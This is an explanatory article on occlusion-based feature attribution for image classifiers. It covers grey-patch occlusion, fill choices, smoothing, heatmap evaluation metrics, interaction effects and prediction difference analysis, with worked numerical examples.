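# Occlusion-Based Feature Attribution for Image Classifiers: Grey Patches, Generative Inpainting and Smoothed Perturbations

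## How covering part of an image measures its importance

Occlusion attribution is a family of methods for finding which parts of an image a classifier relies on. The researcher covers part of the image, runs the classifier again, and takes the change in its output as the importance of the covered part. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this with a grey square that they moved across the image, and most later methods are variations on this method. The measurements from across the image form a heatmap, an array that gives each pixel or region an importance value for one class. Many papers call it an attribution map or a saliency map.

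Covering is the awkward step because a classifier cannot run on an image with a hole in it. The covered part must be replaced with something, whether grey, noise, a blurred copy of the original, or new scenery from a second network. This replacement, called the fill, becomes part of the classifier's input and can change the output by itself.

### Scores, probabilities and missing pixels

An image classifier is a function, nowadays usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns one number for each class it knows. A colour image of 224×224 pixels enters as 150,528 values, three for each pixel. The numbers that come out are the class scores, S, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Since raw scores have no fixed scale, most classifiers pass them through the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

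p(c) = exp(S(c)) / [exp(S(1)) + exp(S(2)) + … + exp(S(K))]

Here c is the class in question and K the number of classes. Every score appears in the denominator, so the probability of "dog" can rise because the dog score went up or because the cat score went down.

A convolutional network, the type used in most experiments in this field, first slides small grids of weights over the image. At each position it multiplies every pixel value under the grid by the matching weight and adds the products. This sum needs a value for every pixel, and none of the possible values marks a pixel as missing. Even zero is a colour. It is black in a raw image, and mid-grey in a network whose preprocessing subtracts the average colour of the training images. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) gives that grey as 0.485 red, 0.456 green and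 0.406 blue, on a scale from 0 to 1, for ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers test most of these methods. An ordinary network therefore cannot distinguish a removed region from a photograph of a grey square.

### The formula and a small example

Let x be the original image and r an image of the same size that supplies the fill. The mask m is an array with one value for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 removes it. The masked image is

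x' = m·x + (1 − m)·r

with the multiplication running pixel by pixel. If s is the classifier's output for the target class, the class under explanation, then the importance of the removed region is

A = s(x) − s(x')

Agarwal and Nguyen reverse the mask values, using 1 for a removed pixel, which changes only the notation. For one of their pictures, which shows a freight car, the classifier gives the label "freight car" a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowers this to 0.391, so that part has an importance of 0.441.

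An invented case shows more of the behaviour. Suppose a classifier knows only two classes, dog and cat, and the photograph shows a large dog on grass with a cat in one corner. The target class is dog. Covering four regions one at a time gives these results:

| Region covered | Dog score | Cat score | Dog probability | Importance A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.818 | – |
| dog's head | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.269 | 0.549 |
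| dog's body | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.646 | 0.172 |
| grass | 3.8 | 2.5 | 0.786 | 0.032 |
| cat | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.971 | −0.153 |

The head matters most. Covering the cat raises the dog probability, so the cat has negative importance and counts as evidence against "dog". *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) reports the same effect in real classifiers, where removing negative evidence from images of handwritten digits raised the target output. Heatmaps that keep the sign usually show supporting regions in red and opposing ones in blue.

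However, the cat's importance of −0.153 depends on which output is measured. Covering the cat left the dog score at 4.0 and lowered only the competing score, so measuring the raw dog score would give the cat an importance of zero. Both values are valid because they measure changes in different outputs.

The grass is harder to interpret. Its score of 0.032 might mean that grass is weak evidence for dogs, or that a grey rectangle in the lower half of a photograph slightly disturbs the network. The formula cannot separate these two effects because creating x' both removes the grass and adds the grey fill.

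The importances of single regions also don't determine the effect of covering several regions together. The four values add up to 0.600. Suppose for simplicity that covering several regions shifts the scores by the sum of their separate shifts. Covering all four then leaves a dog score of 0.4 and a cat score of 0.5, so the dog probability is 0.475, a drop of only 0.343. Because the score shifts add, softmax alone accounts for the difference between 0.600 and 0.343. Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this for occlusion of single features and for four methods based on gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each input value). They showed that the importances of the features in every set add up to the effect of removing that set if and only if the model behaves linearly.

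Redundant evidence causes a different error. In a photograph with two similar dogs, covering either one leaves the other in view, so both may score as nearly irrelevant even though the prediction depends entirely on them. A larger patch that covers both would reveal their importance. This is one reason patch size changes the result. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the heatmap concentrates on the main subject only with the larger patches.

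### The cost of a sliding patch

Each masked image requires a forward pass, one complete run of the classifier. Agarwal and Nguyen moved a 29×29-pixel patch over a 224×224 image in steps of 3 pixels. The patch fits into (224 − 29)/3 + 1 = 66 positions along each side, so a single heatmap takes 66×66 = 4,356 forward passes, plus one for the untouched image. They then enlarged the 66×66 result to the full image size by interpolation. Steps of one pixel would have taken 196×196 = 38,416 passes. In the lecture slides *Visualizing the processing in the input*, Fleuret puts the ideal at one position per pixel, which would be 50,176 positions for this image size.

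Coarser settings take much less computation but produce a less detailed map. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) compared their own method with a sliding patch of 64×64 pixels moved in steps of 8, which has only 441 positions if it stays inside the image.

These figures grow only in proportion to the number of regions, but measuring the effect of every combination of d regions takes 2^d forward passes. The four regions above have 16 combinations, while an image divided into 50 regions has about 1.1 quadrillion. Methods that test combinations therefore have to sample a few of them or use gradients to guide the search.

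### Four choices behind every method

An occlusion-based method must specify which region to remove, what to fill it with, which output to measure, and how to combine the results into a heatmap. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, used a similar scheme to sort 26 published methods, some for images and others for tables of data. Their three choices are how to remove features, which model behaviour to analyse, and how to summarise each feature's influence. They don't list the region as a separate choice because the summary determines which sets of features to remove.

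Their notation makes the summaries easy to compare. Let D be the full set of regions, and u(S) the output when only the regions in S remain. The importance in the dog example is then

a(i) = u(D) − u(D without i)

Another method is to add a single region to an empty image, which gives u(i alone) − u(nothing). The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages the effect of adding region i over all the sets of other regions that could already be present. It handles the two dogs better, because adding one dog to a set without the other raises the score, but calculating it exactly requires evaluating every combination of regions.

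Other methods search for a set of regions instead of scoring each one. The deletion objective is to find the smallest region whose removal destroys the target-class score. The preservation objective is to find the smallest region that maintains the score when everything else is removed. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, use a picture of several seals to show how much the two regions can differ. The classifier was still over 90% confident when only a small area with part of one seal's whiskered face remained. Destroying the prediction required a far larger mask that removed the evidence for all the seals.

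Here is how Covert and colleagues classify seven of the methods for images. All seven measure the prediction for a single image, so only two columns differ. (LIME covers random sets of superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.)

| Method | Fill | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with a sliding patch | zeros | effect of removing one region |
| Prediction difference analysis | values sampled to fit the surroundings | effect of removing one region |
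| LIME | a default colour such as grey | weights of a simple additive model |
| RISE | zeros | average output when the region is present |
| Meaningful perturbations | blur | small set whose removal lowers the output |
| Extremal perturbations | blur | set of fixed size that keeps the output high |
| FIDO-CA | pixels from a generative network | small set that keeps the output high |

The columns are mostly independent, so a researcher can take the fill from one row and the summary from another. In *Explaining by Removing*, the longer version of the same work, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) built and compared more than 60 new combinations this way. They also describe the whole family as an application of John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which a person removes one circumstance, holds the rest fixed, and sees whether the effect persists.

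The fill makes it hard to hold everything else fixed. Covert and colleagues count a removal as complete only if any two images that agree on the kept pixels give the same output, whatever the removed pixels contained. A plain grey fill meets this requirement but can still mislead, because the requirement concerns only the information that leaves the image, not what the fill adds. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a green fill, which the classifier may treat as grass and so assign a higher probability to giraffes. Grey can also distort the output. When Agarwal and Nguyen left the freight car in place and greyed out irregular pieces of its background, the probability fell from 0.832 to 0.003, a far bigger drop than when they covered part of the car. It is more likely that the grey patches produced an out-of-distribution image, one unlike anything in the classifier's training, than that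 the background is nearly all that matters. The classifier's output on such an image means little.

### Three meanings of "smoothing"

The literature uses the word "smoothing" for three separate operations, and a single method may use more than one of them.

Blurring changes r by filling the region with a blurred copy of itself instead of a flat colour, which avoids a foreign-looking rectangle. By the test above, the removal is incomplete because the blurred pixels still depend on the original ones. Covert and colleagues note that blur fails to remove large objects with little fine detail, such as mountains, and Dabkowski and Gal say the same of seashores.

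Softening the mask's edges lets m take values between 0 and 1, so the image blends gradually into the fill. If a pixel has brightness 200, the fill is 120 and m is 0.5, the result is 0.5·200 + 0.5·120 = 160. The fill may be of any kind, including flat grey. Petsiuk and colleagues get soft edges by drawing a coarse grid of zeros and ones and enlarging it with interpolation. Methods that learn a mask often add a total variation penalty, which penalises differences between neighbouring mask values. Without some such constraint, the mask can fool the classifier without showing where the object is. Dabkowski and Gal produced a mask that made barely visible changes to a photograph of a tabby cat, after which the classifier no longer recognised the cat.

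Averaging over many perturbations smooths the results without changing the individual masked images. The researcher runs the classifier on thousands of differently masked copies and combines the outputs. Effects peculiar to any one mask tend to cancel, but errors shared by every copy, such as a systematic reaction to grey, remain. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) also averages over many altered copies, but it adds slight noise to the whole image instead of removing regions, and it averages gradients.

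### How researchers score a heatmap

No one has a correct heatmap to compare with, so researchers rely on substitute measures, several of which later work has called into question.

The deletion metric removes pixels in the heatmap's order, from most to least important, and records the target-class probability along the way. The score is the area under that curve, and lower is better because a good heatmap should rank the decisive pixels near the top. In the dog example, with four regions of equal size and the same addition of score shifts, removing the head, body, grass and cat in that order takes the probability from 0.818 to 0.269, 0.130, 0.109 and then 0.475, for an area of about 0.29. Covering the cat causes the final rise to 0.475. The reverse order gives an area of about 0.87.

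The insertion metric reverses deletion by returning pixels to an empty or blurred image in order of importance, and a larger area under the score curve is better. Both metrics are themselves occlusion experiments, so each needs a fill. Petsiuk and colleagues, who proposed both in this form, use a different fill for each. For insertion they start from a blurred copy, because the classifier may classify an oval piece of photograph on a plain background as a balloon. For deletion they set pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can often make up for small blurred areas from the surroundings.

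Localization error is the share of images in which the heatmap fails to locate the object. The researcher keeps the heatmap values above some threshold, draws a box around them and compares it with a box that a person has drawn. The comparison uses intersection over union, the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A value below 0.5 counts as an error. For example, two boxes of 100×100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 50, share 5,000 pixels out of 15,000, so they fail with a value of one third. Agarwal and Nguyen found that a box around the entire image gives an error just under 40% on their ImageNet sample, so a method's error has to be clearly lower than that to show that it locates objects.

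*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, which uses only the heatmap's highest point. If that point falls on the labelled object, it counts as a hit; otherwise, it is a miss. The score is the proportion of hits in each object category, averaged over the categories, and higher is better. Like localization error, the pointing game assumes that the classifier relies on the object. If a network recognises cars by the road beneath them, an accurate heatmap will peak on the road and be counted as a miss.

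The saliency metric of Dabkowski and Gal cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains the whole highlighted region, enlarges it to the classifier's input size and runs the classifier on the crop alone. With a for the rectangle's share of the image area and p for the target-class probability of the crop, the score is

log max(a, 0.05) − log p

Lower scores are better. A crop of a quarter of the image with a probability of 0.8 scores −1.16 in natural logarithms, while the whole image with the same probability scores 0.22. A crop of a tenth of the image that misses the object and gets a probability of 0.05 scores 0.69. The floor of 0.05 keeps the measure stable for very small crops. This is the only measure that runs the classifier on an altered picture without needing a fill, because the classifier receives a crop instead of a masked image. However, the crop is enlarged without preserving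 its proportions, which may stretch its contents.

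## The grey square of Zeiler and Fergus

A network can label a photograph correctly without relying on the object in it. If most training pictures of a breed show the dog on a lawn, the lawn alone may be enough. Accuracy figures don't reveal this, because the label is right either way. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square over the image to test whether their network located the object or used the surrounding context.

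### Three measurements at each position

The eight-layer network was a modified version of the one Krizhevsky and colleagues used to set the ImageNet record in 2012. Zeiler and Fergus trained it for 12 days on 1.3 million photographs from 1,000 classes. Its fifth layer, the last convolutional one, produces 256 feature maps. Each is a 13×13 grid of values that measure how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image.

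For every position of the square, Zeiler and Fergus recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable label, and the total activity of the layer-5 feature map that responded most strongly to the uncovered image. The first measurement gives the simplest heatmap. It shows s(x') instead of the difference s(x) − s(x'), so low values mark the important places.

Zeiler and Fergus used the feature map to test a separate method, which takes up most of the paper. It traces a feature map's activity back through the layers to produce a picture of the pattern that caused it. If the picture is right, covering that pattern should reduce the map's activity. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region in the picture, and Zeiler and Fergus took this as support for their other pictures too.

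### The Pomeranian, the car and the Afghan hound

The first photograph shows a Pomeranian and a ball. The strongest feature map responds to the dog's face, and covering the face lowers both the map's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian". The top label stays "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but changes to "tennis ball" when the square hides the face and leaves the ball in view.

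In the second photograph, labelled "car wheel", the strongest feature map responds to text on the car, but covering the wheel lowers the probability of the correct class the most. The strongest feature map therefore does not always respond to the part of the image that most affects the classification.

The third photograph shows an Afghan hound with people. The strongest feature map picks out the faces, while the probability of "Afghan hound" depends on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses many feature maps, not only the strongest. The top label is also much less stable here, taking ten different values as the square moves, including other breeds, "mortarboard", "academic gown", "neck brace" and "ice lolly". The labels for clothing fit a picture with people in it, but "ice lolly" is harder to explain. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*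 (2017) treats that confusion as a sign that the network needs further investigation. The label map can't show whether the visible part of the photograph or the grey square causes the confusion.

Three photographs are enough to refute the claim that this network relies only on context. The same grey square left the Pomeranian's label intact in most positions, so the presence of grey alone does not explain the result. But three photographs can't show how often the network relies on the object, and Zeiler and Fergus report no count over a larger set of images. The photographs also can't show that the background is unimportant, because a square can hide a dog's whole face but only a small part of a lawn, and the network can still use the rest. The method therefore favours compact objects over widespread context when it is used to test which of the two the network uses.

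### Covering eyes and noses

The 2013 preprint contains a second occlusion experiment, which Zeiler and Fergus left out of the 2014 published version. It tested whether the network responds similarly to the same body part in different pictures, although nothing in its design defines an eye. They randomly chose five photographs of dogs facing the camera, covered the same part of the face in each, and compared the changes inside the network.

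For image i, let ε(i) be the list of feature values at one layer before covering, minus the values after covering. Only the sign of each change enters the comparison. The Hamming distance H counts the places where two lists differ, and the score adds it up over all pairs of different images:

Δ = Σ H(sign ε(i), sign ε(j)), for i ≠ j

If covering the left eye raises and lowers the same features in every dog, Δ is small. Suppose the changes in two dogs have the signs + − + + − and + − − + −. They differ in one place out of five, or 0.2 as a share. Zeiler and Fergus report the results as a mean sign change:

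| Layer | Random part | Nose | Left eye | Right eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.067 ± 0.007 |
| 7 | 0.073 ± 0.014 | 0.069 ± 0.011 | 0.068 ± 0.013 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |

At layer 5, covering an eye has a clearly more consistent effect than covering a random part of the dog. At layer 7, the differences are smaller than the reported spread. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers may be discriminating between breeds.

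Some of the consistency at layer 5 could come from covering the same part of the frame in each picture. Features at that layer still depend on position in the image, and the eyes of dogs photographed from the front probably fall in similar places. Covering random patches at matching positions in all five pictures would have tested this.

### How patch size changes the map

Zeiler and Fergus do not give the size of their square or the distance between its positions. Both affect the result, and Ancona and colleagues say that the number of pixels removed at once influences it strongly.

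A large patch spreads importance beyond the object. If the object is w pixels wide and the patch is p pixels wide, the patch overlaps the object at w + p − 1 positions along that axis. An object 20 pixels wide can therefore appear 90 pixels wide in the importance map when the patch is 71 pixels wide. A small patch gives finer detail but may leave so much of the object visible that the output hardly changes, and these small differences are noisy. No single patch size suits both small and large objects.

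The attribution map also depends on how software assigns the scores to pixels. It can give each score to the pixel at the centre of the patch. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, instead gives each pixel the average score of all the patches that contained it. The difference shows in a row of pixels where only one matters, covered by a patch three pixels wide that moves one pixel at a time. If covering the decisive pixel lowers the classifier's output by A, the first method gives A to three neighbouring pixels. Averaging gives A/3, 2A/3, A, 2A/3 and A/3 to five pixels, a wider spread that peaks at the decisive pixel. Both methods use the same forward passes.

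Step size can add a pattern to the attribution map. In XAITK, another explanation toolkit, *SlidingWindow* defaults to a 50×50 window that moves 20 pixels at a time. Because 50 is not a multiple of 20, some pixels away from the edges fall under two windows along each axis and others under three. A method that adds up scores without correcting for this will produce a grid unrelated to the image.

### Two wheels

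The earlier example of two similar dogs showed that covering one thing at a time can miss redundant evidence. The opposite error also occurs, and a photograph of a car with two visible wheels can illustrate both errors. Suppose one classifier gives "car" a score of 8 if it detects at least one wheel, while a second gives that score only if it detects both. Otherwise, each gives a score of 0.

| | Either wheel suffices | Both wheels needed |
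|---|---|---|
| Both visible | 8 | 8 |
| Only the front visible | 8 | 0 |
| Only the rear visible | 8 | 0 |
| Neither visible | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion score of each wheel | 0 | 8 |
| Sum of the two scores | 0 | 16 |
| Effect of covering both | 8 | 8 |

Covering both wheels lowers each classifier's output by exactly 8 points, but the heatmaps differ. The first classifier's heatmap is blank over both wheels, although the prediction depends on nothing else. The second's attributes the full 8 points to each wheel, so the total is twice the real effect. Someone comparing the heatmaps would wrongly conclude that the first classifier doesn't use the wheels and that the second relies on them very heavily.

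The Shapley value, which averages a wheel's effect with and without the other wheel present, gives 4 per wheel in both cases. These values add up to the right total, but they don't distinguish "either" from "both", which the occlusion scores at least do. A single number per wheel can't represent everything in the table's first four rows.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes occlusion as a Shapley estimate from a single coalition, or set of other features that are present, which for occlusion is always the rest of the image. The paper adds that the estimate is unbiased when the features outside the patch are independent of those inside. This holds only if "independent" refers to how the classifier combines the features. Even if two wheels appeared in photographs with no statistical connection, occlusion would still give 8 for the second classifier, where the Shapley value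 is 4.

Ancona and colleagues measured how much this problem affects trained networks. They set one input value at a time to zero and recorded the drop in the output. They then drew 100 random sets of n values from each input, zeroed each set together, and correlated the actual drop with the sum of the single drops. They averaged the correlation over a thousand inputs per dataset, for n from one up to about 80% of all values. The correlation is perfect by definition at n = 1, and it fell steadily as n grew in all their experiments, although it stayed fairly high for medium-sized sets in simple models.

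In one example, they ranked the pixels of a handwritten zero by single-pixel occlusion and by Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Removing pixels in the occlusion order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients order had the larger effect. Single-pixel occlusion had found the few pixels with the largest individual effects but missed the groups of pixels that matter together.

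### Which interactions a patch's score contains

A Taylor expansion rewrites a function as a sum of terms around a chosen starting point. Some terms involve one variable, and others involve products of several, so the expansion separates what a pixel does alone from what it does in combination. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, start from the image in which the fill has replaced everything. With r for that fill, the output for the real image x is

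f(x) = f(r) + Σ ψ(i) + Σ J(S)

Here ψ(i) is the effect of pixel i alone, and J(S) is the additional effect that appears only when all the pixels in the set S are present. They proved that the occlusion score of a patch P is

A(P) = (sum of ψ(i) for all pixels i in P) + (sum of J(S) for all sets S with at least one pixel in P)

The score thus includes in full every interaction that the patch takes part in, even if most of the pixels involved lie elsewhere.

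For the wheels, treat each wheel as one variable. The interaction is then

J = f(both) − f(front only) − f(rear only) + f(neither)

When either wheel suffices, the interaction J is 8 − 8 − 8 + 0 = −8. Each wheel has an effect of 8 alone, so adding the interaction brings its score to 0. When both wheels are necessary, J is 8 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 8. Each wheel has no effect alone, so adding the interaction brings its score to 8. The interaction is negative when parts are redundant and positive when they are needed together, and in both cases occlusion adds it to the score of every part involved.

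The more parts an interaction involves, the more times occlusion counts it. Deng and colleagues use an invented classifier for study rooms whose output is 3 for a book, plus 2 if a book, a desk and a lamp are all present. With all three in view, the output is 5, but occlusion gives the book 5, the desk 2 and the lamp 2, for a total of 9, because it counts the shared 2 points three times. By their standard, a fair method divides each interaction among the parts so that the shares add up to the whole.

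The formula also explains much of the effect of patch size. When a patch is large enough to hide both wheels, its score includes their entire interaction once, so the score is 8 for either classifier. However, every pixel under the patch gets that same score, including those on the bodywork between the wheels.

An earlier paper, *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), appears to contradict this account. It found that a patch's score contains only the interactions among pixels inside the patch. The results differ because the 2021 paper starts from the original image instead of the filled one. Measured from the original image, pixels outside the patch don't change, so every product that involves such a pixel is zero.

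Both versions give the same score for the first wheel classifier. Let a and b be 1 for a visible wheel and 0 for a hidden one. Starting from the filled image, the output is 8a + 8b − 8ab. Starting from the original image, with the changes written as a' = a − 1 and b' = b − 1, the same function is 8 − 8a'b'. Hiding one wheel makes a' = −1 and b' = 0, so the output stays at 8. Occlusion counts the interaction repeatedly in the first version and misses it in the second, but the score is 0 in both.

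Taylor expansions require smooth functions, but many networks contain units whose response has a sharp corner at zero. Deng and colleagues therefore analyze a smoothed version of such networks. The formula for J uses only the outputs for the four combinations, so the wheel example holds without smoothing.

### A French horn becomes a notebook

Everything above applies to a patch of any colour, but grey adds a separate problem. *Network Visualization Based on Occlusion Sensitivity*, a tutorial from MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, contains a clear example. ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, correctly labels a photograph of the writer playing a French horn. When he covered part of the horn with a 71×71 square in which every colour value was 128, the label changed to "notebook", but it remained "French horn" when the same square covered his head.

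He guessed that the network classified the grey square as a notebook. If so, the fill itself added evidence for another class. The Pomeranian photograph contained a real ball, so its "tennis ball" result, though similar, may not have come from the fill.

A made-up example shows how much this could distort the heatmap. Suppose there are only two classes, and the horn has a score of 6 and the notebook 2. The horn's probability is then 0.982. Covering the valves lowers the horn score to 3, and the grey square raises the notebook score to 5, so the horn's probability falls to 0.119 and the importance is 0.863. If the fill had left the notebook score at 2, the probability would have been 0.731 and the importance 0.251. Recording the raw horn score would avoid this error, since it falls by 3 in both cases, but would not help if the grey also lowered the horn score directly.

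The square over the head is a partial control. It shows that a grey square does not produce "notebook" wherever it appears, but the square's effect may still depend on what surrounds it, and moving the square can't remove such an effect. For instance, a square between two hands may resemble a held object more than a square in front of a face does.

MathWorks then centred the square on each of the 224×224 pixels in turn, producing 50,176 masked images. The horn's probability was lowest when the square covered the valves and valve slides, so MathWorks concluded that these matter and the bell does not. At the borders, the code trims the square to fit the image. In a corner, only 36×36 pixels of the square remain, about a quarter of its full area, so the test is weaker for objects near the edge.

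Zhou and colleagues filled the patch with random pixel values instead of grey in 2014, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). Random values avoid a uniform square, but coloured noise is no more natural in a photograph than a grey patch. Agarwal and Nguyen later measured how attribution maps change when only the fill changes.

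### The plain method today

The sliding patch remains a standard tool. MATLAB has a built-in function for it, and MathWorks' *Understand Network Predictions Using Occlusion* still describes the typical mask as a grey square. Its example is Laika, a cross between a poodle and a cocker spaniel. GoogLeNet has no class for this cross, and its scores are 0.23 for "miniature poodle", 0.17 for "toy poodle" and 0.11 for "Tibetan terrier". Separate maps for these classes, made with a 15-pixel mask and steps of 10 pixels, link the dog's back to the poodle classes and its mouth and ears to the terrier.

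If the heatmap is right, the network should label photographs that show mainly Laika's face "Tibetan terrier". MathWorks tried one, and the network gave that label with a probability of 0.57. One photograph is little evidence, but the procedure is good because it tests the heatmap on an unaltered image.

The same documentation compares occlusion with Grad-CAM, a method that weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients. The two methods usually give similar maps. Grad-CAM is typically faster and has no patch to adjust, but its map for GoogLeNet has only 7×7 cells before it is enlarged.

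Default settings vary widely between programs. XAITK's window covers 2,500 pixels, while Xplique, a library from DEEL, uses a 3×3 patch filled with zeros. Two people who run occlusion on the same classifier and photograph could get very different maps if they use different programs with their default settings.

Medical studies also use the method often, with very different patches. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation* moves a 28×28 patch of grey value 128 in steps of 14 pixels, which gives 225 positions on a 224×224 image. For brain scans, *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies* sets cubes of 3×3×3 voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels) to zero and averages the maps of 100 people. *Explainability in mulimodal deep transformation models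 for stroke outcome prediction* (2025) uses blocks of 18×18×4 voxels, which contain 48 times as many voxels as those cubes. The best size depends on the scan's resolution, but a cube of 27 voxels is likely to leave most of a larger damaged area visible. This is the two-wheel problem again, and averaging over 100 people does not solve it if the damage is redundant in each of them.

The display can also mislead. *Deep Learning Discrimination of Colorectal Cancer using Retinal Fundus Photographs* rescales occlusion values to a 0–1 range to compare cases. If each map has its own scale, a region whose removal lowers the prediction by 0.001 can look as important as one whose removal lowers it by 0.5. Printing the largest raw drop beside each map would prevent this.

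*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that filling occluded regions of tissue images with zeros or solid colours creates textures that no real tissue has and can give misleading results. It suggests blur or inpainting as more realistic replacements. It also says that occlusion takes too much computation to use on more than a selection of patches or representative tiles.

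## Sampling the missing patch: prediction difference analysis

A grey square replaces the covered pixels with one arbitrary colour. Prediction difference analysis instead tries many possible fills and averages the classifier's output over them, so the result depends less on any single fill. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko introduced the method in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008), and Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues adapted it to images and deep networks in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017).

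### Averaging over an unknown feature

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko wanted to know how a prediction would change if one feature of the input were unknown. A few classifiers accept "unknown" as a value, but image networks don't. Retraining the classifier without the feature would also work, but for images this would mean a new network for every patch. The practical option is to run the existing classifier with every possible value v of feature i and average the outputs, weighting each value by its probability given the rest of the input:

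p(c | x without i) = Σ p(v | x without i) · p(c | x with v in place of i)

The weights are hard to estimate when there are many features. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko therefore treated the features as independent and replaced p(v | x without i) with p(v), which is how often v occurs in the data overall.

This approximation is poor for images because neighbouring pixels usually resemble each other. Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016) give the example of a red pixel in a clear blue sky in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier version of their paper. Such a pixel is very unlikely even though red is a common colour. Suppose a missing sky pixel can only be blue or red, and the classifier gives "kite" a probability of 0.2 with blue and 0.7 with red. If blue has a probability of 0.99 given the surrounding sky, the exact sum is 0.99·0.2 + 0.01·0.7 = 0.205. If red and blue are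 equally common across all photographs, the approximation gives 0.45. The real pixel was blue, so removing it changes the prediction by 0.005 under the exact sum and by 0.25 under the approximation.

Drawing fills from p(v) is marginal sampling, and drawing them to fit the remaining pixels is conditional sampling.

### Patches and their surroundings

Zintgraf and colleagues expected a network to be robust to the loss of a single pixel, so they removed square patches. For conditional sampling they assumed that a patch depends mostly on the pixels just around it, and that this relationship is the same everywhere in an image. Their algorithm has five steps:

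1. Select a patch of k×k pixels and a larger square of l×l pixels that contains it.
2. Draw 10 fills for the patch from a model of how patches depend on the rest of the larger square.
3. Run the classifier on the image with each fill and average the 10 probabilities.
4. Compare this average with the probability for the original image, and add the result to the running total of every pixel in the patch.
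5. Move the patch by one pixel and repeat. At the end, divide each pixel's total by the number of patches that covered it.

They usually set k to 10 and l to 14. The larger square then holds 14·14·3 = 588 colour values, of which 300 belong to the patch and 288 to a border two pixels wide. The model is a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution over all 588 values. In the 2016 version, Zintgraf and colleagues estimated its means and covariances from about 25,000 ImageNet patches. Let a be the patch values, b the border values, μ their means and C the blocks of the covariance matrix. The standard formulas for a Gaussian then give the distribution of the fill:

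mean of a given b = μ(a) + C(ab) C(bb)⁻¹ (b − μ(b))

covariance of a given b = C(aa) − C(ab) C(bb)⁻¹ C(ba)

The mean is a weighted sum of the border colours, so this model can extend smooth sky across the gap but can't produce an eye. The covariance doesn't depend on b, so the fills vary as much in a clear sky as in a patch of fur. The fills match the local colour better than grey does, but they don't look like real photographs.

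For marginal sampling, Zintgraf and colleagues copied the patch at the same position from other images. Each fill is a piece of a real photograph but rarely fits the picture around it.

### Weight of evidence

The comparison in step 4 uses a measure called weight of evidence, which Zintgraf and colleagues took from the 2008 paper. The odds of a class are p/(1 − p), and the weight of evidence of a patch w is

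WE = log2 odds(c | x) − log2 odds(c | x without w)

If removing a patch lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the odds fall from 9 to 1.5. The weight of evidence is log2(9) − log2(1.5) = log2(6), or about 2.6 bits. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 is the same change in probability but gives only about 1.8 bits, because log odds change faster when the probability is near 0 or 1.

The odds become infinite at a probability of 1, so Zintgraf and colleagues first replace each probability p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training images and K the number of classes. With 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes, a probability of 1 becomes 0.9992.

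As in plain occlusion, negative values mark evidence against the class. In a photograph that GoogLeNet correctly labelled "cockatoo", the bird's face had positive values and parts of its body had negative ones. Zintgraf and colleagues think the body was evidence for the network's second choice, "white wolf".

Log odds also remove a distortion from the earlier example of the dog and the cat, where the four importances added up to far more than the effect of covering all four regions. In weight of evidence, the dog's head scores 3.6 bits, its body 1.3, the grass 0.3 and the cat −2.9. Their sum, 2.3 bits, is exactly the effect of covering all four regions. With two classes, the log odds are the difference between the class scores, so if the score shifts add up, the weights of evidence do too. With more classes, the log odds depend on a sum of exponentials of the other classes' scores, and the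 match is no longer exact.

For similar classes, it matters whether a map measures changes in the raw class scores or in the probabilities after the softmax. Zintgraf and colleagues mapped AlexNet's three most probable classes for a photograph of elephants, and all three were kinds of elephant. The score maps look alike because the same features identify any elephant. The probability maps differ because they show which features favour one kind of elephant over the others, in this case the ears.

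The same procedure works for units inside the network, using the difference in activation instead of the log odds. In a middle layer of GoogLeNet, one feature map responded mostly to animals' eyes and another mostly to the background.

### What the maps show

Conditional sampling gave more concentrated maps than marginal sampling, with importance gathered more closely around the object in Zintgraf and colleagues' photographs of an ostrich and a saxophone. Marginal sampling also assigned high importance to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. This difference follows partly from the definition, since conditional sampling gives a patch a high score only if the patch both affects the class and is hard to predict from its border.

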